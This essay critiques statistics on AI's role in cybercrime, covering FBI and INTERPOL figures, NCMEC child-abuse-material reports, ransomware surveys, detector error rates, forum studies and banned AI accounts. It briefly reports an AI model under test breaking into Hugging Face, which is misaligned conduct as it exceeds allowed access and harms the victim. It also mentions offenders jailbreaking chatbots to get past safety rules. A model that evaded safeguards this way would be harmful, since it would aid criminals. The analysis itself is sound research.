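In April 2026 the FBI published its first count of AI-related complaints. It counted 22,364 among the 1,008,597 complaints for 2025 (2.2%). They accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in reported losses (4.3%).

A complaint qualifies if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)". The definition does not require evidence that the offender used AI. News coverage omitted this distinction. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), for example, presented the $893 million as money scammers had stolen using AI.

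The share of complaints that mention AI varies greatly by crime:

| Crime type | All complaints | Mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

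These shares may be too low, because the FBI's breakdown by crime type covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints. The FBI does not explain in its notes on the data why the rest are left out.

Phishing and business email compromise come last, although writing convincing messages is one of the most obvious criminal uses of AI. A likely reason is that nobody can reliably tell from an email whether a chatbot wrote it. Some deepfakes are easier to spot. The FBI describes fake job interviews in which the applicant's lip movements do not match the voice. As deepfakes improve, such signs will become rarer, and the number of complaints that mention AI could fall even as criminals use it more.

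Victims can also mention AI when the offender did not use it. They may mistake a stiffly worded message for a chatbot's, or a voice on a poor phone connection for a cloned one. This is a particular problem with investment fraud, where "AI" is often part of the sales pitch. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) describes schemes that promoted fake AI trading platforms. A victim who wrote "they promised me an AI trading robot" would be mentioning AI even if the criminals had used none. The FBI describes its labels in general as covering the medium or tool used in a crime, so analysts may exclude some of these complaints, but its definition of the AI label would include them.

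The true share of cases involving AI could be higher or lower than 2.2%, because some victims don't mention AI that offenders used and other people mention it wrongly. Suppose that offenders used AI in 400,000 of a million cases, 20,000 of those victims mentioned it, and 2,000 other people mentioned it wrongly. The count would be 22,000, or 2.2%. It would be the same if offenders had used AI in only 10,000 cases, 2,000 of those victims had mentioned it, and 20,000 other people had mentioned it wrongly.

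The FBI reports $632 million in AI-related investment losses, compared with more than $8 billion in all investment losses, and takes the gap as proof that many victims do not realise AI was involved. Many probably don't, but the gap would be the same if most investment scammers had not used AI.

People whose complaints mentioned AI lost $39,900 on average, nearly twice the average for all complaints. The type of crime explains two thirds of the difference, without assuming that AI makes a given scam more profitable. Investment fraud, which causes very large losses, made up at least 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. If the AI-related complaints had involved the usual losses for investment fraud and for other crimes, their average would still have been about $33,600.

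Even if every mention of AI were correct, the $893 million would not measure uplift. Investment complaints that mention AI had an average loss of $145,000, but a scammer with a written script might have taken just as much. The FBI reports that criminal organisations in Southeast Asia force trafficked people to work on many cryptocurrency investment scams. If AI replaces some of that labour, the criminals save money, but the people they scam may lose as much as before. The $893 million is not an upper limit on uplift either, since AI may have increased losses in complaints that do not mention it.

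The FBI's count of complaints that mention AI has no trend yet, because the FBI did not track AI references in earlier years. If the count doubles in 2026, the cause could be more use of AI, more news about AI scams, or analysts growing used to applying the label. The FBI could estimate counts for earlier years by applying the same definition to a random sample of complaints from 2022 to 2024. This would remove differences in coding, but the trend would still measure how often people mention AI.

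### INTERPOL's 55%

Four months later, INTERPOL (2026) gave a much larger figure, stating in a press release that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol* repeated the figure as 55% of all reported digital crime on the continent.

The figure comes from an INTERPOL survey of 49 African member countries, 36 of which replied with information from police, cybersecurity units and judicial authorities. INTERPOL asked how often they saw AI in cybercrime cases and offered the answers "frequently", "occasionally", "rarely", "never" and "not sure". It added the 8% that answered "frequently" to the 47% that answered "occasionally" and described the total as the share of cases that involved AI.

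These are almost certainly percentages of countries, not cases, because a single case cannot involve AI "occasionally". The numbers also fit, since 3 of 36 countries is 8% and 17 of 36 is 47%. If so, officials in 20 countries saw AI in cybercrime at least occasionally. The survey would have produced the same 55% if AI had featured in 5% of cases in those countries and in none elsewhere, which would be less than 5% of cases overall. Each country also seems to count equally, so Seychelles would have as much weight as Nigeria.

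The officials' answers probably reflect impressions more than counts. INTERPOL found that most frontline officers had no training in recognising AI-generated content and only 22% of digital forensic units had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats. Underreporting was described as a problem by 89% of respondents. INTERPOL calls the 55% a dramatic increase from previous years but does not give an earlier figure alongside it.

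INTERPOL also reports that cybercrime losses in Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and identified victims from 35,000 to 87,000. It attributes the growth in victims mainly to AI-facilitated scams, theft of login details and automated deception. But the average loss per victim was about $5,500 in both years, so total losses rose because more victims were identified.

In 2025, police broke up a Zambian network that INTERPOL held responsible for $300 million in losses and 60,000 victims. If the 2025 totals include that network, it accounts for more than the entire increase in both losses and victims. The figures would then depend heavily on which cases police solved that year.

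### Reports of child sexual abuse material

American law requires online companies that find child sexual abuse material to report it to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

About three quarters of the latest increase came from Amazon AI Services, which submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. Amazon was scanning data it planned to use to train AI models. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the company was looking for known abuse material, including in data from the public web, and was not aware that its models had ever generated any.

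The mistake arose because the reporting form had only one box labelled "Generative AI", which companies ticked for very different reasons, as the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Amazon ticked it because the files it reported were in AI training data. In the first half of 2025, Amazon sent 380,000 of the 485,000 reports with that label, and it later confirmed that none concerned AI-generated material. It had also set its scanner to flag doubtful matches, so many of the files may not have been abuse material.

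The misunderstanding lasted about six months. The New York Times described the 485,000 reports as an explosion of AI-made abuse material, and the press release for a Senate bill cited the article. NCMEC could not correct the misunderstanding from the data alone because Amazon's reports did not contain the files or enough other detail.

NCMEC has since published a breakdown of the 2025 reports. Its figures are rounded down, so they add up to slightly less than 1.5 million.

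| Subject of the report | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material in training data, other companies | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file with a text prompt to try to generate it | 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to an abuse file without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as chatbots | 3,000 |
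| Role of AI unknown | 133,000 |

Without Amazon, about 330,000 reports remain, roughly five times the total for 2024. The full-year data suggest that Pfefferkorn went too far in writing in January 2026 that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material, although that was a fair reading of the evidence about Amazon. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate such material. Some of the growth probably reflects better detection by AI companies, which can see what users upload and type. Nobody knows how much, because there is no survey to compare the reports with.

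The same data also undercount AI-made material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. Companies had labelled just over 11,000, although the form had let them flag individual files since October 2023. Counting ticked boxes would have greatly overestimated AI-made material in 2025, while counting companies' file labels would have missed most of what NCMEC's staff found.

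AI involvement is closer to uplift in child sexual abuse material than in fraud, because an AI-generated image would not exist in that form without AI. But some offenders would otherwise have edited photographs by hand or shared older material. NCMEC has identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-made abuse material in 2024 and 2025, although it cannot observe how many would have escaped abuse without AI.

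Other categories show how strongly a change in the law can affect reporting. The REPORT Act of 2024 required companies to report the online enticement and sex trafficking of children as well as abuse material. In 2025, reports of enticement rose by 158% and of trafficking by 323%. NCMEC attributes both increases partly to the new law, and regards the trafficking figures as a more realistic picture of abuse that was already happening.

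### What long series can show

Official statistics are most useful for AI research when they cover many years under stable definitions. Losses reported to IC3 grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release. They then grew by 21% in 2023, 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. Growth of 26% is therefore not unusual enough to need AI to explain it. However, cryptocurrency prices and the pandemic affected the earlier years, and AI may have kept losses rising when they would otherwise have levelled off.

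The crime survey estimates that there were 817,000 incidents of computer misuse against individuals in England and Wales in the year to June 2026, 23% more than a year earlier but 54% fewer than in the year to March 2017. If AI has made it easier to hack ordinary people, better security or a change in criminals' targets has so far more than offset the effect.

In the British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey for 2025, 20% of businesses had experienced at least one cybercrime in the past year, about the same as in the previous survey. This result predates the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November 2026. The percentage also counts a company with one incident the same as a company with fifty, so it could stay level even if AI let existing attackers hit the same companies far more often.

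## Deciding whether AI was involved in an attack

The FBI's and INTERPOL's figures on AI depend on what victims and police officers noticed. Academics and security companies have produced other estimates, and the published shares of cybercrime linked to AI range from about 2% to 84%. The estimates differ mainly because they count different things, most of which are poor measures of uplift.

### Four claims about AI

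Suppose a ransomware gang breaks into a law firm and a news report links the attack to AI. The report could mean any of four things:

1. The gang has used AI for something, such as translating its website.
2. The gang used AI in this attack, perhaps to correct the grammar of the ransom note.
3. AI did a step that the attack needed, such as writing the email that tricked an employee into giving away a password.
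4. Without AI, the attack would not have happened or would have done less harm.

Only the last claim is about uplift. The attack needed an email, but a gang member might have written one that worked just as well. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports a 54% click rate for both AI-written phishing emails and emails written by human experts.

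The share of attacks "linked to AI" depends heavily on what "linked" means. Suppose a gang carries out 100 attacks a year. It uses AI in 30 of them, AI does a necessary step in 10, and 2 would have failed without it. The share is 100% if every attack by a gang that uses AI counts, and 30%, 10% or 2% under the narrower definitions.

Stronger claims about AI's role in an attack need more evidence. One leaked chat message can show that a gang has used AI. To show that AI was involved in a particular attack, investigators need traces from that attack, and to show that AI did a necessary step, they have to reconstruct how the attack worked. They can only estimate uplift, for example from what the gang managed in earlier attacks, because the victim's computers hold no record of what the gang could have done without AI.

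### The MIT Sloan paper

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, attributed 2,272 of the 2,811 ransomware attacks it counted to "AI-enabled" groups. The resulting figure of 80.83% has been widely repeated. Two of the four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a company that sells software for managing cyber risk.

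Siegel and colleagues labelled eight groups as AI users and counted every attack by those groups. They do not describe any check for AI in individual attacks. For each label they cited one source:

| Group | Attacks | Source cited for the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web article about attacks expected in 2025 |
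| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | US government advisory |
| BlackBasta | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security company's account of stopping an infection |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's page about one victim |
| FunkSec | 74 | Security company's study of the group's use of AI |

The four government advisories support the labels for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks (75%). These technical guides from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency explain how each group operates. They describe familiar methods, such as phishing, using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched software, and do not report that the groups used AI.

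The title of the article on Akira describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is poor evidence about attacks in 2024. Only the source for FunkSec is clearly about a ransomware group's use of AI, and FunkSec carried out just 2.6% of the 2,811 attacks. Other groups may also have used AI, but the cited sources give little evidence that they did.

The total of 2,811 also covers only ten ransomware groups. It exactly matches the sum of the 2024 column in another of the paper's tables, which lists attacks by ten "AI-associated" groups. The 539 attacks outside the 80.83% came from two of those groups, Play and Medusa, so Siegel and colleagues call both groups AI-associated in that table but leave them out of the AI total. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Generative AI to Accelerate Ransomware Attacks* reports that the security company Securin counted 7,061 victims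 across 117 groups for its own 2025 report.

The paper's own numbers are almost flat, although it describes a surge in AI-driven ransomware. The eight labelled groups carried out 2,262 attacks in 2023 and 2,272 in 2024, a rise of 0.4%, while attacks by Play and Medusa rose 10%. Even these figures are doubtful, because the table gives RansomHub 117 attacks in 2023, but the group started in February 2024, according to the government advisory the paper cites.

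Siegel and colleagues also cite the 1,265% rise in phishing that SlashNext reported as evidence that AI-generated phishing has grown by more than 1,000%, but SlashNext counted phishing emails of every kind. They also call WannaCry and NotPetya AI-powered attacks, but both were 2017 outbreaks of malicious software that used no AI and spread by itself through a flaw in Windows.

The claim grew stronger with each retelling. In the body of the paper, 80.83% of attacks "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI", which describes the groups behind the attacks. In the executive summary, AI "drives" 80% of ransomware attacks. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, then wrote that more than 2,272 attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence".

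Later in 2025, security researchers publicly criticized the paper. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes Kevin Beaumont, who called the findings "almost complete nonsense". Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, objected that the paper claimed without evidence that nearly every major one used AI. Marcus Hutchins, who helped stop WannaCry, said he burst out laughing at the title and laughed even harder at the methodology.

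Beaumont's position goes too far in the other direction. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes a post in which he wrote that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". His evidence was that companies responding to attacks keep finding the same causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. Their records identify how attackers got in, but may not show whether a chatbot helped write a script. The records are good evidence that AI had not given ransomware gangs new ways to break in, but they do little to show that the gangs did not use it.

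Critics also raised a possible conflict of interest. According to Techzine, Safe Security was funding the collaboration and two MIT professors sat on the company's board. The title page identifies two authors as Safe Security employees but does not mention the funding or the board seats. These ties give readers a reason to check the figure, though they do not make it wrong.

MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". The school also rewrote its article about the research. In *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, Church still warns that attackers regularly use AI but no longer refers to the paper. Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. MIT Sloan does not appear to have published a revised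 version.

### The 84% claim

In October 2026 CBS News reported an even higher figure in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. The figure came from Semperis (2026), a company that sells protection for identity systems, the software that controls who can log in to a network. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families*, Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack.

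Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* states that "84% of attacks weaponized AI in some way". The CBS News headline also refers to attacks, but the article gives 84% as the share of surveyed victims. The two shares can differ because 69% of the organisations had suffered several successful attacks within a year. If 100 organisations each suffered three attacks, and 84 of them saw AI in only one, AI would have featured in 84 of 300 attacks, or 28%.

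Semperis also gives narrower figures. 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" attack, and 44% said attackers had exploited the respondents' own AI agents or systems. These add up to 84%, so the headline figure may be their sum. If it is, more than half of the 84% are cases in which attackers abused AI that the victim had installed. An intruder who steals files through a company's AI assistant may not have used any AI of their own. That is a real danger, but it differs from the effect of giving offenders access to AI.

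At most, the survey supports the claim that, as far as respondents could tell, offenders used AI in these attacks. Some respondents may have had a forensic report and others only a guess based on a well-written email. Semperis does not explain in its summary what counted as evidence.

The survey also does not test whether AI made the attacks more harmful. The share of victims who paid a ransom fell from 78% in 2024 to 69% in 2025 and 59% in 2026. AI evidently did not stop that decline, although the share might have fallen further without it.

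Another survey's wording is closer to a claim of uplift. Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) states that 65% of ransomware victims "confirmed AI use made the attack more effective". The survey had 953 respondents, according to CISO Community's *AI-Powered Ransomware Makes Attackers More Successful, Survey* (2026). But "confirmed" is the wrong word, because the victims were giving opinions about how effective the attack would have been without AI.

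### Traces of AI in an attack

The clearest evidence comes from malicious software that contacts an AI model while it runs. An analyst who takes the program apart can recover the prompts and often the name of the model. In LAMEHUG, an example described in CrowdStrike's threat report, the prompts leave no doubt that AI was involved. They also show that the software asked the model for commands to collect information about the infected computer. A programmer could have written those commands into the software directly, which is a reason to doubt that the AI provided much uplift.

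ISACA's *AI-Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups* reports that attackers increasingly use this kind of software in live operations. But much of AI's help comes while the offender is working on their computer. Investigators see the offender's prompts only if police seize the computer, the offender leaves files exposed, or an AI company checks its account logs.

Code style is a weaker sign. Malware usually reveals little about what it is doing, while chatbots tend to write code that includes explanations of what it does. The security company Elastic found malware with long, self-explanatory status messages and with em dashes, which few programmers type in code. But some human programmers write this way too, and an offender can ask the model for a plainer style. The offender may also have bought the malware from someone who used AI, without using AI themselves.

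An attacker's behaviour can also point to AI. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* analyses a ransomware attack on British schools that the security company Bitdefender investigated. On 13 September the attacker ran a command and repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later. The attacker changed one part of it after another 49 seconds, then completely rewrote it for a different tool 47 seconds after that. The rewrite took about as long as the small correction, whereas a person would normally need longer for a rewrite.

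The delay before each of the nine retries was 40 to 101 seconds, no matter how much the attacker had changed, while moving on to a new task took minutes. Baciu suggests that a person chose the tasks and a language model handled the retries. The attacker also tried to reach the schools' backup software with the wrong port and login method, which Baciu considers typical of a model writing from memory instead of checking the manual.

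Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's computer, so Baciu cannot identify the model or rule out that a person was copying text between a chatbot and the school's network. The attacker would have used AI either way, so the evidence for AI involvement is good, though indirect.

AI may also have linked the schools' separate systems of user accounts, which the attacker had to do to get from one school to the next. Baciu thinks this repetitive troubleshooting suits a language model, but calls that an interpretation, not a finding.

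Uplift is harder to judge. The attacker used ordinary Windows tools and a few public hacking programs, so an experienced criminal could have done the same without AI. AI might have saved such a person an hour, or it might have helped a less skilled attacker who would otherwise have given up after the first school. Investigators would need to know who the attacker was to tell which happened.

In November 2026, three weeks after Semperis published its 84% figure, Baciu described the attack as the first of its kind that Bitdefender had investigated. Both statements can be true because Semperis counted AI in any role, but the contrast shows how much such findings depend on the definition of AI involvement.

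To detect deepfakes, analysts look for lips that do not match the voice, blurred edges around a false face and unnatural sounds in cloned speech. But they need a recording, and most victims do not record their calls. Phone networks and video services also compress calls, which can erase small flaws or add new ones.

Victims of deepfakes can sometimes explain what persuaded them, which is unusually direct evidence of whether the attack would have worked without AI. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. According to police, the employee had suspected that the original message was a scam, but the call removed those doubts. The attack seems to have been failing until the fraudsters used AI. They might have persuaded the employee another way, but few cases offer stronger evidence of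 uplift.

### Detectors for AI-written text

Investigators cannot interview the authors of a million spam emails. They can run the emails through a text detector, a program that estimates whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. Such programs make two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of human-written texts that it correctly leaves alone. The share of emails that it flags is therefore

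flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

The first product gives the correct flags and the second gives the false alarms. Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 12% of emails as AI-written. The true share of AI-written emails is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or about 8%. Out of 1,000 emails, AI wrote about 82, and the detector catches 74 of them. It also flags 46 of the 918 emails that people wrote, so more than a third of the 120 flagged emails are false alarms.

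When few emails are AI-written, the estimated share depends heavily on the detector's specificity. With the same 12% flagged and 90% sensitivity, a specificity of 99% would imply a true share of about 12%, and a specificity of 90% would imply 2.5%. At 88% specificity, false alarms alone would account for every flag.

A change in specificity can also create a false trend. If people start to write more like chatbots, the detector will flag more human-written emails. Suppose AI writes 8% of emails in each of two years, and sensitivity stays at 90%. If specificity falls from 95% to 90%, the flagged share rises from about 12% to 16%, even though AI use has not changed.

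Researchers measure these error rates on texts whose authors they know. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes a small test that used 5,000 human-written emails and a rewrite of each by Vicuna 13B, an open model. But nobody knows which models criminals use, and the paper identifies text from unknown or new models as a fundamental difficulty. A detector that catches 90% of Vicuna's emails might catch far fewer from a later model.

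A large study by Wei Hao and colleagues, *Do Spammers Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2025), estimates false alarms using emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the email security company Barracuda to run AI-text detectors on unsolicited and malicious emails it had caught between February 2022 and April 2025. They assumed that people had written nearly all the emails sent before ChatGPT's release, so flags on those emails were mostly mistakes. The rate of these flags gave them a baseline for the later months.

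By April 2025, the detectors classed 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise emails as AI-written. If the detectors had the error rates from the example above, the corrected shares would be 54% and 11%. Correction raises the spam share because missed AI emails outnumber false alarms. The reverse is true for business email compromise, so correction lowers its share.

The baseline is a sensible check, but it cannot correct for later changes in how people write. The sample also includes only emails that Barracuda caught, so the shares could differ among emails that got past its filters. Even so, the result for spam is too large to be easily explained by ordinary detector error, so it is good evidence of large-scale AI involvement.

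Victims also seem to miss most AI-written fraud. Only 0.5% of complaints to the FBI about business email compromise in 2025 mentioned AI, while the detectors flagged 14% of emails. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because most fraudulent emails fail and never lead to a complaint, but detector errors are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

The study does not measure uplift. AI appears to have written about half of the spam, but spammers had been sending large numbers of messages for decades before chatbots. Hao and colleagues found that the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer errors than the human-written ones, but did not convey more urgency. This suggests that spammers were using AI more to improve their wording than to change their tactics. The study does not establish whether better wording led more people to respond.

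### Comparing the published shares

The four most prominent figures have different units as well as different standards of evidence:

| Share | Source | What it counted | Strongest claim it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | FBI | Complaints that mention AI, out of all complaints in 2025 | Offenders used AI in these cases, if the complaints are right |
| 55% | INTERPOL | Apparently countries whose officials see AI in cybercrime cases frequently or occasionally, out of 36 | Offenders used AI in some cases in these countries |
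| 81% | Siegel and colleagues | Attacks by eight groups labelled as AI users, out of attacks by ten groups in 2024 | These groups have used AI for something |
| 84% | Semperis | Apparently ransomware victims who reported AI in some role, out of 1,200 surveyed | Offenders used AI against these victims, or abused the victims' own AI |

The four shares don't all measure the same thing, so they can't be meaningfully averaged or read as a trend. Someone who treated the 81% for 2024 and the 2% for 2025 as the same measure would conclude that criminals had almost stopped using AI. None of the four is the share of attacks in which an investigator found evidence of AI, and none is an estimate of uplift.

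### Attacks by AI systems under test

Some attacks clearly would not have happened without AI but involve no offender. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The strongest of the four claims about AI is true of that attack, but it is not uplift from misuse.

Research prototypes can cause similar confusion. In August 2025 the security company ESET reported finding PromptLock, which it described as the first AI-powered ransomware. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built it as an experiment and uploaded it to a malware-scanning site during testing, so including it in a count of criminal AI tools would have been wrong.

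Incidents during testing can do real damage, so they should be counted, but separately from misuse. Suppose a country records 30 break-ins by AI agents in one year, 20 directed by criminals and 10 carried out by models under test. The next year, developers isolate their tests properly and no test leads to a break-in, but criminals use agents for 30. The combined total is still 30, even though misuse has risen by 50%.

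## What offenders' forums and AI companies' records show

Forensic investigators look for signs of AI use after an attack, in whatever traces the offender left. Two other sources show what offenders do earlier, while they are choosing tools and preparing attacks. On underground forums, offenders discuss which AI products they have tried. AI companies keep records of what users ask for, including users they later ban for misuse.

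Offenders' forums and AI companies' records show whether offenders have adopted AI, which neither benchmarks nor crime statistics measure. An offender who tries a chatbot for a week and then goes back to an old script leaves no sign of this in crime data, but may complain about the chatbot on a forum.

### The CrimeBB study

The most extensive study of forums uses CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has gathered from hacking and fraud forums. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched it for 13 terms, including "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept every thread with at least one matching post.

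The search found 808,526 threads up to 10 December 2025. Removing those that began before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, left 97,895. Many of these were still not about AI, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt".

Hughes and colleagues used three methods to choose threads for close reading. They took 300 at random, spread across dates and forums, and another 300 spread across topics that a statistical model had identified. They then used an open language model to pick out 2,603 more that seemed to be about AI-assisted coding or hacking. Two researchers analysed all 3,203 threads, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

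The random threads were essential because about a fifth of the threads the language model picked were irrelevant, and the rest made AI coding look much more common than it was. The model also had to label each thread, for example as one in which AI had helped someone overcome a barrier. Almost all of its labels were wrong, so counting them would have produced precise but worthless figures on uplift.

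### Skilled coders and ready-made scripts

Forum users who praised AI had mostly used it for ordinary programming, often in a legitimate job or a hobby project. One had tried ten scripts for downloading emails, all of which failed, before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. People who could already program used AI instead of searching the web for error messages and copying code from other sites.

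Beginners got much less out of AI. They often didn't know what to ask for, and when the code failed they couldn't tell which part was wrong. They could also get ready-made attack scripts, which other forum members sell or give away. These scripts already let people attack without knowing how to program, so many beginners didn't need an AI to write code for them.

Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a forum user using AI to find a new software flaw or to meaningfully improve malicious software. They also found no market for AI tools that run denial-of-service attacks or manage networks of infected computers.

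Chatbots sold for crime, such as WormGPT, attracted a lot of interest, but mostly from people asking for free access. The apparent developers of one such product withdrew it and admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". In 2023, Zilong Lin and colleagues studied 212 criminal AI services, which relied on only eight underlying systems. A growing number of such products is therefore weak evidence of growing capability.

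Many users instead tried to jailbreak mainstream chatbots, that is, trick them into ignoring their safety rules. After late 2024, they complained that working methods were hard to find and lasted only days or a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make AI-assisted crime harder, even though people can get around them. The complaints support this but probably overstate the difficulty. Someone with a reliable jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, because the AI company would block it once it became public.

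### Bots, search-engine fraud and romance scams

The clearest effects were in schemes that earn very little per attempt and were already heavily automated. An example is search-engine fraud, in which people build worthless websites, push them up Google's rankings and earn money from advertisements. Forum users filled these sites with AI-written text, and one recommended copying a list of local doctors from a directory and having a language model turn it into hundreds of pages.

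Romance scammers and sellers of fake sexual content used AI to write messages, create pictures and pass identity checks. One seller reported answering customers in a cloned voice and occasionally holding live deepfake video calls.

Wider use of AI did not always increase offenders' income. Some romance scammers believed that they were losing victims to companion chatbots. Google's AI summaries were drawing visitors away from the worthless websites, so their owners made more pages to make up for earning less from each. The amount of AI-written spam could therefore rise while spammers' income fell, and a count of AI-written pages would be a misleading measure of how much they had gained.

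Some forum users sold fake nude images of real women, and one 2023 advertisement offered them for $1 each. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices to measure how well safeguards work, since few people would pay for an image that any chatbot would make for free. Prices can also change because of demand or competition, but they don't depend on victims' reports.

### The first half of 2026

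The original sample ends before AI agents became widespread, so Hughes and colleagues added data up to 10 July 2026. From January, forum users adopted Claude for coding in large numbers, as legitimate programmers were doing. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results. People mostly used agents for routine administration and running bots. Many announced that they had finished a program with AI's help and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

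The evidence for 2026 is weaker than for earlier years. The researchers read 575 threads from the new sample, and the language model had selected 548 of them. Its earlier selections had exaggerated the importance of AI coding, and these may too. The rise itself is probably real, because mentions of Claude also increased rapidly in early 2026.

The study found 97,895 matching threads over three years, and 175,290 after it was extended by only seven months. More discussion of AI could explain the increase, but so could newly added forums or more posts that mention AI in passing. Hughes and colleagues do not explain it, so it cannot be used to measure adoption.

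The study behind the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* has now found widespread adoption of AI, but this had not transformed hacking by mid-2026. The headline is therefore too strong, and the study's message to industry, "don't panic yet", fits the findings better.

### What forums leave out

CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join. State hackers and closed ransomware gangs, which have the most money and skill to build something effective with AI, seldom discuss their methods there. The study is therefore good evidence about small-time offenders but poor evidence about the groups behind the most damaging attacks.

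What forum members say about AI also differs from how they use it. Sellers exaggerate, beginners repeat news stories, and successful offenders have reasons to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues respond that a major advance would have created a visible market, because forum members usually sell tools and guides based on whatever works.

This argument is reasonable for malware, which beginners have to get from another criminal, but weaker for AI agents, which anyone can get directly from an AI company. In the study, when forum users asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others generally told them to use the AI companies' own agents. No criminal market developed because nobody needed one, so its absence does not show that few offenders use agents.

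A smaller study by Benoît Dupont and colleagues, based on 160 threads from January to July 2025, also found that forum users were sceptical of AI and rarely succeeded with custom-made criminal chatbots. Neither study covers the rise in attacks by AI agents that British officials have seen since September 2026.

### Banned accounts at Anthropic

AI companies can see what offenders ask a model to do, not only what offenders choose to write in public. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It covers only accounts with enough detail to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

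Most of the offenders used Claude to prepare attacks. For example, 560 of them (67%) used it to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or getting from one computer to others in the same network.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points were for the offender's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model and the way of accessing it could enable the harm, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second.

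The score does not measure uplift, because it does not estimate what the offender could have done without Claude. Skilled offenders get more points for their skill, although they may need less help. An attack that never happened can also score points for its potential impact.

The offenders' methods changed less than the scores. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Searching for user accounts inside a victim's network rose 8.9%, while phishing fell 8.6%. A small shift in behaviour can greatly change the share of accounts above a threshold if many were just below it.

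### When better detection looks like more misuse

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk. An invented example shows that it could account for all of it:

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk offenders using the model | 800 | 800 |
| Share of them that the company bans | 10% | 10% |
| Higher-risk offenders using the model | 200 | 200 |
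| Share of them that the company bans | 20% | 50% |
| Total bans | 120 | 180 |
| Higher-risk share of bans | 33% | 56% |

Suppose an AI company gets better at recognising higher-risk offenders and bans 100 of them instead of 40, while still banning 80 others. The higher-risk share of bans rises from 33% to 56%, as it did at Anthropic, even though offenders in this example behave as they did before.

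Guru and colleagues argue that the increase in requests for help inside victims' networks reflects a real change. It may, but better detection of such requests would produce the same pattern. They also write that the number of offenders using AI is growing, but they don't give the number of accounts in each half of the year, which would also depend on detection.

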